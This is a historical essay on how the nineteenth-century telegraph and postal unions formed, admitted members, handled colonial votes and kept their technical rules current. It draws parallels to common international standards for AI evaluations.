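# What the early telegraph and postal unions can teach about international standards for evaluating AI

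## What were the telegraph and postal unions, and what problem did they solve?

The International Telegraph Union and the Universal Postal Union were among the first permanent international organisations. Twenty governments founded the Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 so that telegrams could cross Europe's borders under one set of rules. In 1874, delegates from 22 countries met in Bern and founded the General Postal Union to do the same for letters. Its members renamed it the Universal Postal Union (UPU) in 1878. Both bodies still exist, and nearly every country belongs to them. Governments have now begun to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the two unions are an obvious precedent for anyone who wants governments to use common methods.

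### Messages at the frontier

In 1850 a telegram from Paris to the German state of Baden went by wire only as far as Strasbourg. A French operator there wrote the message down and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it across the Rhine to Kehl, where Baden's network took over. This account comes from *Paris, 1865* (2015), a history by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Telegraph Union's successor. Each country used its own equipment and rules, so operators had to write messages down at the border and send them again on the next network.

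Prussia and Austria linked their telegraph lines by treaty in October 1849, the earliest such treaty on record. Operators from both countries still passed telegrams to each other at a shared station in Oderberg, on the frontier. The line could not carry messages both ways at once, so Austrian telegrams had priority on even days and Prussian ones on odd days. Prussia had also needed agreements to reach its own borders, because its lands were scattered among those of other German states. When it decided in 1848 to run lines from Berlin to its borders, it had to conclude 15 conventions with those states for rights of passage.

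Foreign telegrams were also expensive, partly by design. Carsten Tank Nielsen, who ran Norway's telegraphs, recalled in 1885 that each administration used to keep its domestic rates as low as it could and balance its budget by charging as much as possible for international and transit traffic.

Letters had always crossed borders in mailbags, and the main problem with international mail was the price. *The Universal Postal Union (UPU)* (Avaria, 2024), a short paper from the Postal Union's own secretariat, gives the example of a letter from Bavaria to the United States, which could take any of six routes, with postage varying almost twentyfold between them. Each country along the way calculated its share in its own currency and system of weights. In an 1862 letter quoted in Linn's Stamp News, Montgomery Blair, the American postmaster general, complained of "many embarrassments in foreign correspondence"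 and asked for countries to act together.

France profited from some of the disorder. Richard John's *Projecting Power Overseas* (2015) describes the fees that the French post office charged on mail passing through the country. The post office charged far more to carry a letter across France in a sealed bag, say from the United States to Italy, than to deliver one from Lille to Marseilles, and the surplus kept French domestic postage cheap. The American post office ran a deficit of $7 million in 1863, much of which went to Europe in gold to settle accounts.

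Treaties between pairs of countries could remove these obstacles one at a time, and governments signed many of them. The U.S. Philatelic Classics Society, which studies old stamps and mail, lists American postal conventions with 24 partners from Bremen to Hawaii, though two never took effect. But the number of treaties needed grows quickly, because *n* countries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The twenty states that came to Paris in 1865 would have needed 190 agreements for each to have terms with every other. One common treaty could replace all 190, and a twenty-first country could sign it once instead of negotiating 20 more agreements. The 192 countries that belonged to the Postal Union in 2024 would need 18,336 separate agreements.

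Europe never had close to all 190 agreements, since many pairs of countries exchanged too little traffic to need one. The Mystic Stamp Company, a stamp dealer and therefore not an ideal source, reports that at one point Germany had 17 postal agreements, France 16 and the United Kingdom 12. But the figure of 190 also understates the difficulty. A telegram from Spain to Russia had to cross the countries in between, so a treaty between Spain and Russia was little use until those countries had also accepted a route, a price and a way of dividing the money. Any later change, such as a new kind of apparatus, meant reopening every agreement it affected.

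### Paris, 1865

Neighbouring states had already started to combine their telegraph treaties. Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed the Austro-German Telegraph Union at Dresden in 1850. A year later its members agreed to use the Morse apparatus on all their international lines and to connect those lines physically, which made the border offices unnecessary. In 1855 France, Belgium, Sardinia, Spain and Switzerland set up a West European union. Its treaty was almost a copy of the Austro-German one, apart from lower rates and a clause on languages.

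At Stuttgart in 1857, the Austro-German members also divided their rules between two texts, an arrangement that both later unions adopted. The convention is the treaty that founds a union and states its lasting principles, such as the legal relations between members, and only governments can change it. The regulations contain the detailed technical rules, so that telegraph officials can revise them as equipment improves without reopening the convention.

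Western and central Europe still had different rules, despite several treaties meant to reconcile them. A single telegram could fall under two or more slightly different sets of regulations, as ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference* explains. In 1864 the government of Napoleon III therefore invited the states of Europe to Paris to write one general treaty. It did not invite Britain, where private companies ran the telegraphs.

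The conference opened on 1 March 1865 with the French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, in the chair. He and the ambassadors left most of the drafting to a committee of special delegates, mostly the heads of the national telegraph services, which met 16 times in March and April. Some states had sent two delegates and others one, so the Swiss envoy proposed that each country have a single vote, and the others agreed, according to *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), an account in ITU's journal. The ambassadors signed the convention on 17 May, and it took effect on 1 January 1866. Only 11 of its 63 articles were new. The rest closely followed earlier conventions, which probably helps explain how twenty governments finished in two and a half months.

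The French text, in ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)*, is mostly practical. The signatories kept the Morse apparatus for international lines, though only "provisionally". They replaced charges by distance with a uniform rate for each pair of countries, though a very large state could split its territory into up to two zones. The basic charge covered up to twenty words, and every further ten words, or part of ten, added half the basic charge. If the rate between two countries was 3 francs, a telegram of 35 words cost 6 francs.

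Charging by the word requires everyone to count words the same way, so the delegates also set rules for counting. A word could have at most seven syllables, and anything beyond that counted as another word. Figures counted as one word for every five digits. The franc was the common unit, with a fixed equivalent in each currency: 40 Austrian kreuzer, 25 Russian kopecks, 8 Prussian silver groschen.

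The sender normally paid the whole charge at the start, so the states had to divide it among themselves. Each state credited its neighbour with the part of the charge that covered the journey from their common frontier to the destination. The neighbour kept its share and did the same for the next state. Administrations drew up these accounts every month and paid the balance every quarter. The convention also gave everyone the right to use the international telegraph and promised secrecy, but each government kept the power to stop any private telegram it thought dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or morals.

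France wanted a permanent commission with a delegate from each member, but the Paris conference did not agree to one. At the next conference, in Vienna in 1868, the members accepted a more modest Swiss proposal and set up the International Bureau, a small permanent office in Bern under a director. It gathered statistics and circulated proposals but could not give members orders.

### Bern, 1874

Countries had tried to do the same for the post two years before the telegraph conference. In May 1863, at American prompting, delegates from 15 countries that produced 95 per cent of the world's correspondence met in Paris and agreed on 31 rules. One set 15 grams as the maximum weight of a single letter, and another capped the transit fee on a foreign letter at half the inland postage. But the rules were a guide for future treaties between pairs of countries, and the delegates created no permanent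 body to look after them, as John points out.

Heinrich von Stephan, a senior postal official of the North German Confederation, drew up the plan for a full postal union. According to the UPU, the Swiss government called a conference in Bern for 15 September 1874 at his suggestion. Eugène Borel, the Swiss minister in charge of the post, had visited von Stephan in Berlin beforehand and presided over the conference, according to the historian Madeleine Herren in *The story of the Universal Postal Union*. The delegates signed a treaty on 9 October. France, which had the most to lose from cheap transit, did not sign until May 1875, and the treaty took effect on 1 July.

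Under the first article of the *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union* (English text in "The World and Japan" Database, University of Tokyo), the member countries formed "a single postal territory" for the exchange of mail. The treaty set a general rate of 25 centimes for a letter of up to 15 grams sent to any other member country, whatever the route. A country could for the time being charge from 20 to 32 centimes to suit its currency, and could add up to half the general rate if a letter travelled more than 300 nautical miles by sea.

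Under the most original provision, each post office kept all the postage it collected and owed nothing to the office that delivered the letter. Post offices therefore didn't need most of the accounts that the telegraph administrations had to keep. The arrangement was also roughly fair as long as about as many letters came in as went out, since each office was paid for the letters it sent and delivered incoming ones for free.

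Every member guaranteed the right of transit across its territory. The delegates kept the fee for carrying other countries' mail but capped it. The sending office paid 2 francs per kilogram of letters, or up to 4 francs if the mail travelled more than 750 kilometres through one country. A kilogram of letters brought in more than 16 francs at the standard rate, so the 2-franc fee took at most about an eighth of the postage. The offices weighed the transit mail for only two weeks and used the result to settle accounts until someone asked for a new count.

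In other ways the postal delegates followed the telegraph model. The postal administrations could write detailed regulations by common consent, separately from the treaty. Each country had one vote at the congresses, which were to be held at least every three years. Members paid for an International Bureau of their own in Bern, which published information, circulated proposals and gave an opinion on a dispute if the parties requested one. For a binding decision, the administrations in dispute chose arbitrators from among the other members.

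The Telegraph Union agreed in 1932 to merge with a separate union for radiotelegraphy. The merged organisation, ITU, is now a United Nations agency and had 193 member states at its 150th anniversary in 2015. The Postal Union kept its name and its seat in Bern, and has been a United Nations agency since 1948.

### AI evaluations and the standards for them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, a government institute that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computers might prepare 100 practice systems, each with a known weakness, give the model the tools a human attacker would use, and count how many systems it gets into. The result depends heavily on testing choices that can't be seen from the number alone. If each attempt on a system has a one in five chance of success, testers who allow one attempt per system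 will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. Testers in another country who test the same model just as honestly, but allow ten independent attempts and count a system as broken if any of them works, will report about 89 per cent, because the chance of failing all ten times is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11 per cent.

An evaluation standard is an agreed rule for how an AI evaluation is designed, run, scored or reported. For example, it might require every tester to allow ten attempts with the same tools, and to publish the success rate for a single attempt as well. The telegraph union's seven-syllable limit on the length of a word was a similar rule, somewhat arbitrary but useful because everyone counted by it. With such a rule, a government can compare its results with another country's. A developer that offers one model in many countries can hope to have it tested only once, and a country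 without the staff to run difficult tests can rely on someone else's.

In *Public International Unions* (1911), the American political scientist Paul Reinsch argued that governments formed unions for communications first because delays at frontiers obstructed trade too much for nations to tolerate them for long. He found a different motive in manufacturing, where a country that had imposed costly improvements on its own industry wanted its competitors to accept them too. AI evaluation seems closer to the manufacturing case, since a developer that tests thoroughly, and holds back a model because of what it finds, loses time to rivals that do not. Differences between countries' tests mostly cause no delay at frontiers, because a model reaches users abroad over the internet, unless a country makes its own test a condition of release.

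## How did the unions win nearly every country as a member?

The Postal Union began with 22 countries in 1874. It had 58 members in 1891, and 63 delegations signed its convention in 1906, according to political scientist Ellen Ravndal's *From an Inclusive to an Exclusive International Order* (2016). It now has 192 members. The Telegraph Union began with 20 states in 1865, and its successor, the ITU, has had 194 since Palau joined in September 2024.

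The Postal Union grew faster at first. Japan joined in 1877, Argentina in 1878 and Mexico and Peru in 1879, and most of Latin America belonged by the early 1900s. The Telegraph Union remained mainly European until the merger of 1932, partly because private companies ran the telegraphs in some countries, above all the United States. Both bodies had a second burst of growth as the European empires ended. ITU's *Member States* lists 78 of today's members as joining before 1950, 13 in the 1950s and 103 since then. The total in 1950 was somewhat higher than 78 because it included groups of colonies and countries that have since broken up, such as Czechoslovakia. The list is a poor guide to the Telegraph Union's size in earlier years because it seems to count entry into the separate radiotelegraph union as well. It shows the United States as a member from 1908, although the country never joined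 the Telegraph Union.

### Running a network was enough

In practice, a country could join either union if its government ran a postal or telegraph service, even if it was not a sovereign state.

In 1868 private companies still ran the telegraphs in Britain, so Britain could not join the Telegraph Union. But the government ran the telegraphs in India, and at the Vienna conference that year the British signed the convention in the name of British India. ITU dates India's membership from January 1869 and Britain's own from February 1871, after Britain had nationalised its domestic telegraphs. Sweden shared a king with Norway and conducted foreign relations for both countries, but Norway sent its own delegates to the telegraph conferences, signed separately and paid its own dues, and nobody objected. Egypt and Bulgaria were still formally subject to the Ottoman sultan when they joined. Egypt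 signed the postal treaty in 1874 and joined the Telegraph Union in 1876, and Bulgaria joined the Telegraph Union in 1880.

The telegraph convention was open to any *état*, or state, but the postal delegates chose a broader word for their treaty's members, *pays*, or countries. To see how much difference this made, Ravndal compared the Postal Union's 58 members in 1891 with the Correlates of War dataset, which many political scientists use to decide which states existed in a given year. Only 27 of them were in the dataset. Eight more, including the United States, were independent countries that had apparently been left out by mistake. Another eight were colonies or groups of colonies. The remaining fifteen, such as Hawaii, Tunisia, Norway and the Congo Free State, had partial or uncertain sovereignty.

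The unions had a practical reason to overlook legal status. A telegram to Cairo is only useful if the operators there count words and settle accounts in the same way as everyone else, whatever Egypt's legal relationship to the sultan. The delegates were also relaxed about status because most of them ran postal or telegraph services and were used to dealing with whoever ran the service across the border.

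The unions' test for membership, a working post office or telegraph service, was less neutral than it looks. Reinsch, writing in 1911, expected the unions to encourage "all civilized countries" to join, and a country counted as civilised enough if it had such a service. Much of Africa and Asia could meet the test only through a service that a colonial government ran. An applicant also needed someone to send its request through diplomatic channels, which excluded peoples whom no foreign ministry recognised.

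Some governments joined for prestige as much as for the mail. *Who Joins the Club*, an analysis from Columbia University's school of international affairs, describes Japan's entry into both unions as part of a campaign to show the Western powers that it was modern. Japan was then bound by unequal treaties with those powers, and the unions were among the few places where it sat as their equal, with one vote like each of them.

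### Joining without a negotiation

A state could join the Telegraph Union by notifying the government that had hosted the last conference. That government then told the other members. The members did not vote, and the newcomer took on all the obligations and received all the benefits at once.

The postal treaty of 1874 was harder for overseas countries to join, because someone had to pay for sea transport. Under Article 17, as given in "The World and Japan" Database, the applicant's post office wrote to the postal administration that managed the International Bureau. The applicant had to reach an agreement with the members that already exchanged mail with it, and leave the cost of sea transport for a further agreement. The managing administration then informed all the members. If none objected within six weeks, the country became a member, and the diplomats had only to draw up a formal act.

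The postal union's admission procedure was still too slow. British India applied in November 1875, and the members had to hold a special conference in Bern early in 1876 before they could admit it, along with the French colonies. Japan joined under the same rules in June 1877. In 1878 the Paris congress dropped the procedure and let countries join "upon their demand", in the words of the new convention, quoted by Ravndal. Requests again went through diplomats, who passed them to the Swiss government but no longer had anything to negotiate.

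Members could also withdraw from the Postal Union with one year's notice after the first three years, so a government that was unsure about joining did not risk much by doing so.

### Services that members could skip

The treaty required little that a post office could not already do. It left domestic postal laws unchanged, and members could keep their existing treaties or form closer unions among themselves. Even the rules that applied to everyone had exceptions. For example, a post office that lost a registered letter owed 50 francs in compensation, unless its national law exempted it from liability for such losses.

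Article 12 of the treaty left harder services to separate agreements among whichever countries wanted them. One was the letter with declared value, an insured letter for which the sender states what the contents are worth and the post pays that amount if the letter disappears. Another was the money order, which a person buys at one post office and a recipient cashes at another. Both make post offices responsible for other people's money, and a country with badly guarded mail coaches, or a treasury that did not trust its neighbours' clerks, might well have refused to join a union that required them.

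Side agreements helped settle disagreements as well as attract members. Gustave Moynier, who published a book on the unions' bureaus in 1892, noted that the Postal Union sometimes moved a subject into a side agreement when it could not reach unanimity (cited in Douglas Howland's 2014 *An alternative mode of international order*). A proposal that would have failed as a rule for all could then go ahead among the members who liked it, and nobody had to leave. However, this made the service uneven. A sender in Switzerland could post an ordinary letter to any member country on the same terms, but could send an insured one only to the countries that had signed the extra agreement.

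### The cost of staying out

Each new member also made the union more useful to the existing members, which gained a partner without doing anything. The Postal Union's 22 founders formed 231 pairs of countries that could exchange mail on common terms, and by 1891 its 58 members formed 1,653 pairs.

A country outside the Union still had to negotiate separate conventions, and people in member countries paid more to write to it. Under Article 11, a letter from a member to a non-member cost the full Union rate plus whatever the separate convention set for the rest of the journey. If the convention set 30 centimes, a letter that would have cost 25 centimes within the Union cost 55. Outsiders also had no vote on the rules that their neighbours used. As the Union grew, outsiders had fewer countries to deal with on the old terms, and those terms became more of a nuisance to the post offices that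 had to apply them.

This is the logic of a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from following the same rule and no one gains by breaking it alone. It accounts for the later members better than the earliest ones, who had to join before there was much of a network. It also assumes that no country gains from the lack of a common rule, but France did gain from it.

### Why France waited

Because the treaty capped transit fees, France stood to lose part of the income that kept its domestic postage cheap.

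France had often got its way in negotiations with one country at a time. The United States drafted a postal treaty with France in 1852, but the two governments argued for five years over how to divide the postage before signing one. That treaty later expired, and when Elihu Washburne arrived in Paris as the American minister in 1869, he found that the two countries had no postal agreement. He later complained that no nation was harder to make treaties with. The two countries exchanged ratifications of a new treaty in July 1874, three months before the Bern conference made it unnecessary.

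At Bern the same tactic worked less well, because the other countries did not wait for France. France took part in the conference and reserved the right to sign later. The other delegates then added a protocol under which the treaty would bind all of them even if France never signed. France now had to weigh its transit income under the treaty against staying outside while the members exchanged mail on common terms and could send some of it by routes that avoided France. It signed on 3 May 1875, the day the governments exchanged ratifications.

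France obtained conditions, which the governments recorded that day. It could start applying the treaty as late as 1 January 1876, and its parliament had to approve. Payment for transit would follow the route the mail actually took, at the treaty's rates. The members could change the treaty's tariffs only by a unanimous vote of the countries represented at a congress.

The second and third conditions both concern money, which supports the view that transit income was the main obstacle. Mail that crossed the whole of France, such as from Calais to Marseilles, travelled well over 750 kilometres and so fell under the treaty's higher fee for long distances. Payment by actual route presumably protected that revenue. The unanimity rule gave France a veto over further cuts, but it may have offered less protection than it appeared to, since the convention of 1878 replaced the whole treaty three years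 later. Other countries also had special terms. Article 10 of the treaty ("The World and Japan" Database) already exempted the Indian mail and the railways between New York and San Francisco from the common transit rules.

Some other late arrivals wanted votes rather than money. At the Vienna congress in 1891, the South African colonies were still outside the Postal Union, and the British delegation asked for an assurance that they would have a vote if they joined. The president gave it, explaining that the members wanted to complete the union and would have to agree if South Africa demanded a vote.

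### The quarrel over colonial votes

If a government could join once for each network it ran, an empire could hold several seats. The issue first came up at the Telegraph Union's conference in Rome in 1871–72, where Britain sent separate delegations for itself and India and asked for a vote for each. The Belgian delegate warned that other states would want the same and that it would be hard to know where to stop. The Austro-Hungarian delegate suggested letting each telegraph administration vote on technical questions, while each state signed the convention only once.

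Without adopting either position, the delegates decided that they had come to discuss technical matters and had no authority to overrule a government on a political one, so Britain got its two votes. Although they meant to stay out of politics, they had made a political decision in favour of the largest empire. A few days later the Netherlands claimed a second vote for the Dutch Indies, and nobody argued.

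At St Petersburg in 1875 the members made this practice a rule. A state that represented several telegraph administrations could have several votes if it gave notice through diplomatic channels before the conference. Belgium again proposed one vote per state, and Italy proposed a second vote for any country with very heavy traffic, but both proposals failed. Belgium was right about the consequences, and by 1925 Britain, France, Italy and Portugal each held six additional votes.

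The Postal Union handled colonial membership more formally. Its 1878 convention listed the colonies that counted as full members, and a colonial power that wanted another seat had to persuade a congress to amend the list. Members, including colonies, paid for the International Bureau according to their class, with the largest in the first class, which paid the highest fee. The 1876 conference had already put India in the first class and the French colonies together in the third. After 1878 the British Empire had three first-class memberships, so it paid three times as much as Russia. The extra votes were still inexpensive because the Bureau was a small office, but the larger bill made the arrangement look fairer.

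After the First World War, smaller countries without colonies began to object to the extra votes that colonial powers held. At the Madrid conference of 1932 they won a compromise on voting in the Telegraph Union. France kept two extra votes, and Belgium, Britain, Italy, Japan, Portugal, Spain and the United States had one extra vote each. India and the British dominions, the largely self-governing countries such as Canada and Australia, voted separately. Germany and the Soviet Union, which had no colonies, each got an extra vote as compensation. The Greek delegate said he could tolerate some colonial votes but called the compensation votes "incomprehensible, novel, and dangerous".

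Two years later Argentina proposed that only sovereign states should vote in the Postal Union, and Colombia proposed restricting colonial votes to places with their own parliament. Neither proposal passed. Britain also wanted to abolish colonial votes. By its own count, it had 52 colonies and no colonial vote, while eight other countries shared fourteen. It did not count the dominions and India, which had become ordinary members in 1924, as its own.

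### Was this a different kind of international order?

Howland argues that sovereign states, semi-sovereign states, vassals and colonies sat together in the unions as equal members, bound by the same treaty and the same administrative law. He sees this as more than administrative convenience and calls it a striking alternative both to the society of great powers and to imperial domination. The nineteenth century is usually pictured as a time when a few great powers dealt with one another as sovereigns and ruled or ignored everyone else.

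A colony listed as a member had the same rights and paid the same kinds of dues as any other member, and the Telegraph Union's records did not distinguish between sovereign members and the rest. When Britain wanted seats for India and the dominions in the League of Nations after the First World War, an American legal adviser called the idea "an anomaly among anomalies". But as Cambridge University Press' *An anomaly among anomalies or an international norm* (2025) points out, the telegraph and postal unions had included colonies for decades.

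The evidence about who controlled the votes is much less favourable to Howland. In 1876 one official, Alan Maclean, signed the agreement on India's admission for both Great Britain and British India. A representative of the navy minister in Paris signed for the French colonies. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office dismissed the French colonial votes as "mere pocket votes", while the French asked for another vote whenever Britain sought one for a colony or dominion. Neither government seems to have believed that the other's colonies decided for themselves.

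When British officials considered a separate Postal Union seat for Newfoundland in 1930, the Post Office warned that other members would see this as an "underhand" attempt to gain a vote. *Demise of the League of Nations and the Reemergence of Colonial Membership* reports that the British minister Anthony Eden thought Britain could decide for itself how to represent Burma, and that arguments about its size or self-government were only justifications. He hesitated to ask for a seat for Burma in the two unions because it might make it harder to get seats for more "valuable" colonies later.

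Howland's argument holds for some members but not others. Norway, Hungary and Bulgaria ran their own services and spoke for themselves, and the unions gave them a standing that diplomacy did not. Hawaii and the Transvaal had the same standing until the United States and Britain absorbed them. But Egypt and Tunisia, though listed as separate members, were under European control by 1891, and the Congo Free State belonged personally to the king of the Belgians. Colonies did sometimes vote differently from the governments that ruled them. Still, empires could appoint the delegates and decide which colonies were worth a seat, so colonial membership mostly gave them extra votes. The unions were more inclusive than the diplomacy of their time, but they were not an alternative to empire.

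Members probably tolerated the extra votes for so long because a government that disliked a decision could decline to ratify it. The disputes became serious only after 1945, when sovereignty became the issue.

### From open door to sovereign states only

In 1947 both unions restricted new full membership to sovereign states. Countries in the United Nations could join ITU by acceding to its convention, while others needed the approval of two-thirds of the members. Existing colonial members kept their seats. As the colonies became independent, they joined in their own right, both for practical reasons and because membership confirmed that they were states like any other.

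Independence also made former colonies the majority of members. At the ITU's 1973 conference, Zaire and Argentina led a campaign to remove the remaining territories from the membership list. Delegates called their presence an "insult". France, Britain and the United States argued against removal, and Jamaica and Venezuela worried about small islands that could not afford full independence, but the territories lost their seats. In the Postal Union, most territories disappeared from the membership more quietly. Two joint memberships remain, one for British overseas territories and one for the Dutch Caribbean, so the union's 192 members are 190 states and these two groups of territories.

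A few small countries remain outside the Postal Union. Andorra's mail goes through France and Spain, and the United States handles the mail of Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, so all four already have most of the benefits of membership. Running a postal network, the old test for joining, no longer helps much where statehood is disputed. Palestine's post office had been receiving mail directly from abroad since 2016, which would probably have counted for more in 1878. Its 2019 application received 56 votes in favour and 7 against, with 23 abstentions, but 106 members did not reply, and it fell short of the required two-thirds of all members.

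## How did their technical rules become binding and stay up to date?

In June 1875 several telegraph administrations proposed letting senders pay extra to have a telegram go ahead of the others. A Paris convention of 1855, which predated the Telegraph Union, had let anyone buy priority for three times the usual charge, and supporters had tried to bring this back at every conference since 1865. They failed each time, mainly because opponents saw paid priority as a privilege. Meanwhile Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands had begun to offer urgent telegrams on their domestic lines and found them useful.

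*Conférence de St-Pétersbourg* (1927), an article in the Union's journal, describes how the members debated the proposal at their conference in St Petersburg. The International Bureau had drafted new regulations for the administrations to discuss. Supporters of urgent telegrams argued that people use the telegraph when the post is too slow, and that sometimes even the telegraph is too slow. Heinrich von Stephan, who had planned the Postal Union, called the worry about privilege a "platonic scruple" of legislators that neither merchants nor newspapers shared.

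The proposal on urgent telegrams passed by a single vote. Two administrations declared that they would not accept it, so the conference asked their delegates to seek new instructions, hoping the vote would persuade their governments. The governments still refused, so the regulations included urgent telegrams as an option that did not bind any administration that declared itself unable to offer them.

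The rule took effect on 1 January 1876, and each administration then had to get it to its operators. The official text was in French. Alfred Brasher, director of traffic at the Indo-European Government Telegraph Department, later translated the 1885 edition, presumably for offices that worked in English. His translation, ITU's *International Telegraph Convention with Berlin Revision of Service Regulations and Tariffs*, includes the French text beside the English. Clerks charged three times the ordinary rate for urgent telegrams. Operators sent these after government telegrams but before other private ones, and the receiving office delivered them first.

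Ten countries, including Germany, France and Russia, offered urgent telegrams at the start. By 1927 almost all the administrations and companies that had stayed out had adopted them. One of the two that had formally opposed the service in 1875 still refused it, but the other had adopted it even on its domestic lines.

### A short convention and long regulations

In 1865 the founders of the Telegraph Union copied the Austro-German division of 1857 between convention and regulations, but left a lot of detail in the convention. The rule for counting words was still in Article 36 of the convention in 1872, so changing its limit of seven syllables per word meant revising a treaty. The regulations only supplied examples. In the Rome regulations of that year, which ITU has scanned, "New-York" counts as two words and "Newyork" as one, while "Aix-la-Chapelle" counts as three and "Aixlachapelle" as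 one.

The Rome conference therefore asked the Bureau to redraft both texts, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871)*. Permanent matters would go in the convention and everything subject to periodic revision in the regulations. The resulting St Petersburg convention of 1875 had 21 articles, down from 65 in its predecessor. It kept the general principles, such as the secrecy of messages and one vote for each administration. The tariffs moved to the regulations along with the technical rules.

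The convention had no end date, and a state could leave on one year's notice. The members did not reopen it until 1932, but they revised the regulations in London in 1879, Berlin in 1885, Paris in 1890, Budapest in 1896, London again in 1903, Lisbon in 1908, Paris in 1925 and Brussels in 1928. Before the First World War, they never went more than seven years without a revision.

The seven-syllable limit was among the first rules to change. The delegates at St Petersburg considered limits of six and five syllables before deciding to count letters instead, allowing up to 15 per word in Europe and 10 elsewhere. They also began charging by the word for telegrams to and from other continents, but kept the 20-word minimum within Europe because most telegraph services were losing money and could not afford a rate cut. By 1885 the European tables also gave rates by the word.

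The regulations could even cover a new technology without any government having to sign a new treaty. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, the year after the delegates signed the convention. The Berlin regulations of 1885 included a short chapter on international telephone calls. It set the unit at a five-minute conversation and allowed nobody more than two in a row if others were waiting.

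The 1927 article is less enthusiastic. It suggests that the delegates may have gone too far by giving essential and trivial rules the same status, and it notes that the convention and the regulations sometimes contradicted each other. The convention required a uniform charge for telegrams sent between two countries by the same route, but the regulations charged three times as much for an urgent telegram as for an ordinary one. The members tolerated this contradiction for more than fifty years.

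### Why telegraph officials could sign

Only a plenipotentiary conference, whose delegates have full powers to commit their governments, could change the convention. According to ITU's account of the St Petersburg conference, the administrative conferences could revise the regulations but not the convention. Their delegates came from the telegraph services.

Under Article 16, a revision the delegates had signed took effect only once all the member governments had approved it. The delegates at Berlin signed on 17 September 1885 and set 1 July 1886 as the starting date, which gave their governments more than nine months to decide. A foreign ministry could let the head of the telegraphs sign a rule about word lengths because it could object later and because he could not change the principles it cared about.

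Britain's delegate at St Petersburg did not have the authority to sign the convention itself, so the conference had to draw up a separate act of accession for Britain, Gibraltar and India.

The Postal Union did not make this distinction. Postal officials signed its conventions as well as its regulations, with full powers from their governments, and a congress could replace the whole treaty, as the Paris congress did in 1878. The 1927 article makes this point against the Telegraph Union, which had shortened its convention to avoid the trouble of a diplomatic conference, even though delegates with full powers need not be diplomats. The postal example suggests that the two-part treaty was convenient but mattered less than governments' willingness to trust their own officials.

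Eijking argues in *The Micro-politics of International Commissions* that the committee of telegraph officials who drafted the 1865 rules was engaged in a political project, influenced by imperial rivalry and by governments' interest in the revenue. The 1875 conference supports this where money was concerned. Austria-Hungary proposed a single transit charge between any two countries, whatever the route, with the income pooled. Germany proposed to charge for transit by distance, at 20 to 30 centimes for every hundred kilometres. The delegates saw merit in both ideas, but the Austro-Hungarian plan would have cost some countries part of their transit income, and the German one seemed to need more study. Although they had settled the length of a word on the spot, they sent both proposals to the Bureau, which was to report to the next conference.

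### Silence as consent

Administrations could change a rule between conferences. Any of them could ask the Bureau to circulate a proposal, and the regulations changed if the administrations concerned agreed unanimously. About 40 administrations shared the Bureau's costs in 1885, so a single administration that failed to reply could have blocked a proposal that concerned them all.

A rule of 1872 dealt with this problem by counting an administration that did not reply within four months as having agreed. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance. Every member kept a veto but had to use it openly and on time. Once the replies were in, the Bureau announced the change, which took effect after at least two months, or 15 days for a change in rates. A proposal that nobody opposed could therefore become a binding rule in about six months, while the next conference might be several years away. A disputed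 change had to wait until the parties had settled the point.

Administrations applied the same principle to their accounts. If an administration did not question a neighbour's monthly account within six months, the account stood. The two sides did not pursue differences of 1 per cent or less.

All this depended on keeping track of changes, which was the Bureau's main job. Administrations told it about every change in their rates and offices, and telegraphed when a line that carried international traffic broke down or came back into service. They also reported any experiments of their own. The Bureau published the tariffs, an official map, general statistics and a journal in French. When rates changed, it worded the notice so that clerks could copy the new figures straight into their tables.

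Between conferences, it also dealt with questions about how to apply and interpret the rules, and it summarised them for delegates at the next conference, as a report in ITU's archive explains. But it had no authority of its own. The Swiss government supervised its spending, and its director could speak at conferences but not vote. It was also cheap, with an ordinary budget capped at 70,000 francs a year, which the members divided according to their class. At that limit, Germany, in the top class, would have paid about 3,450 francs and Persia, in the lowest, about 410.

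### Room to refuse

The optional status of urgent telegrams was one form of reservation, a member's formal statement that it will not apply a particular rule. The British obtained another at the same conference. The Spectator reported in August 1875 that they objected to unlimited ordinary telegraph service on Sundays. The conference agreed that any country could restrict its Sunday hours if it told the others through the Bureau.

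A government that made an exception to the rules usually had to notify the other members. It could suspend the international service altogether if it informed them at once. If it stopped a private telegram as dangerous, it had to pay for the sender's refund, unless it had announced beforehand that it would not accept telegrams of that kind. In that case, the office that had accepted the telegram paid.

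Exceptions did the least harm when the country that wanted one still carried everyone else's traffic. Some governments did not allow private telegrams in secret language, but Article 6 of the convention obliged them to let such telegrams pass through their territory to countries that did. The delegates of 1875 made no such provision for the telegraphic notice, a new service that was Russia's idea. It was a kind of postcard by wire, limited to ten words and costing three-fifths of the price of a telegram. Nine countries adopted it, and three more agreed to carry it in transit. Germany refused even to carry it, and since so many European routes crossed Germany, the service never became important. The 1927 article suggests that Germany wanted charging by the word and may have feared that a cheap substitute would delay that change.

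Members could also make separate agreements with each other, but only on matters that did not concern the members in general. The regulations listed the main subjects allowed, such as special instruments on particular lines, cheap rates for newspapers and money orders by telegraph. For example, two neighbours could install a faster machine on the line between their capitals, but they could not count words differently in telegrams that went on to a third country. Article 59 of the 1865 convention had already given the common system this priority.

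### What happened when someone broke a rule

The unions had no inspectors, and nobody could fine a member or order it to do anything. Under Article 3 of the telegraph convention, members accepted no responsibility for the service. But the regulations entitled senders to a refund when a telegram went missing or arrived very late, and they set detailed rules for deciding who paid.

A sender had two months to complain about a European telegram. If the telegram had not arrived, the destination office or the intended recipient confirmed this in writing. If it had arrived late or garbled, the sender submitted the delivered copy. The administrations then traced the fault along the route. For a late telegram, they divided the refund in proportion to the delay on each one's lines. If a telegram that cost 6 francs was delayed 40 hours in one country and 20 in the next, the first country's administration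 paid 4 francs and the second's paid 2.

Refunds for garbled telegrams were more complicated. A sender could pay extra to have each office repeat the message back to the one before it. If mistakes still spoiled the message, the administrations split the refund according to how many mistakes each had made, with an omitted or added word counting as one. If several had garbled the same word in turn, the first to do so paid. Administrations had to keep their records for at least six months, or 18 months for telegrams from outside Europe. An administration had to pay the refund itself if it could not produce the proof needed to identify who was responsible, or if it held a complaint until the time for keeping records had run out.

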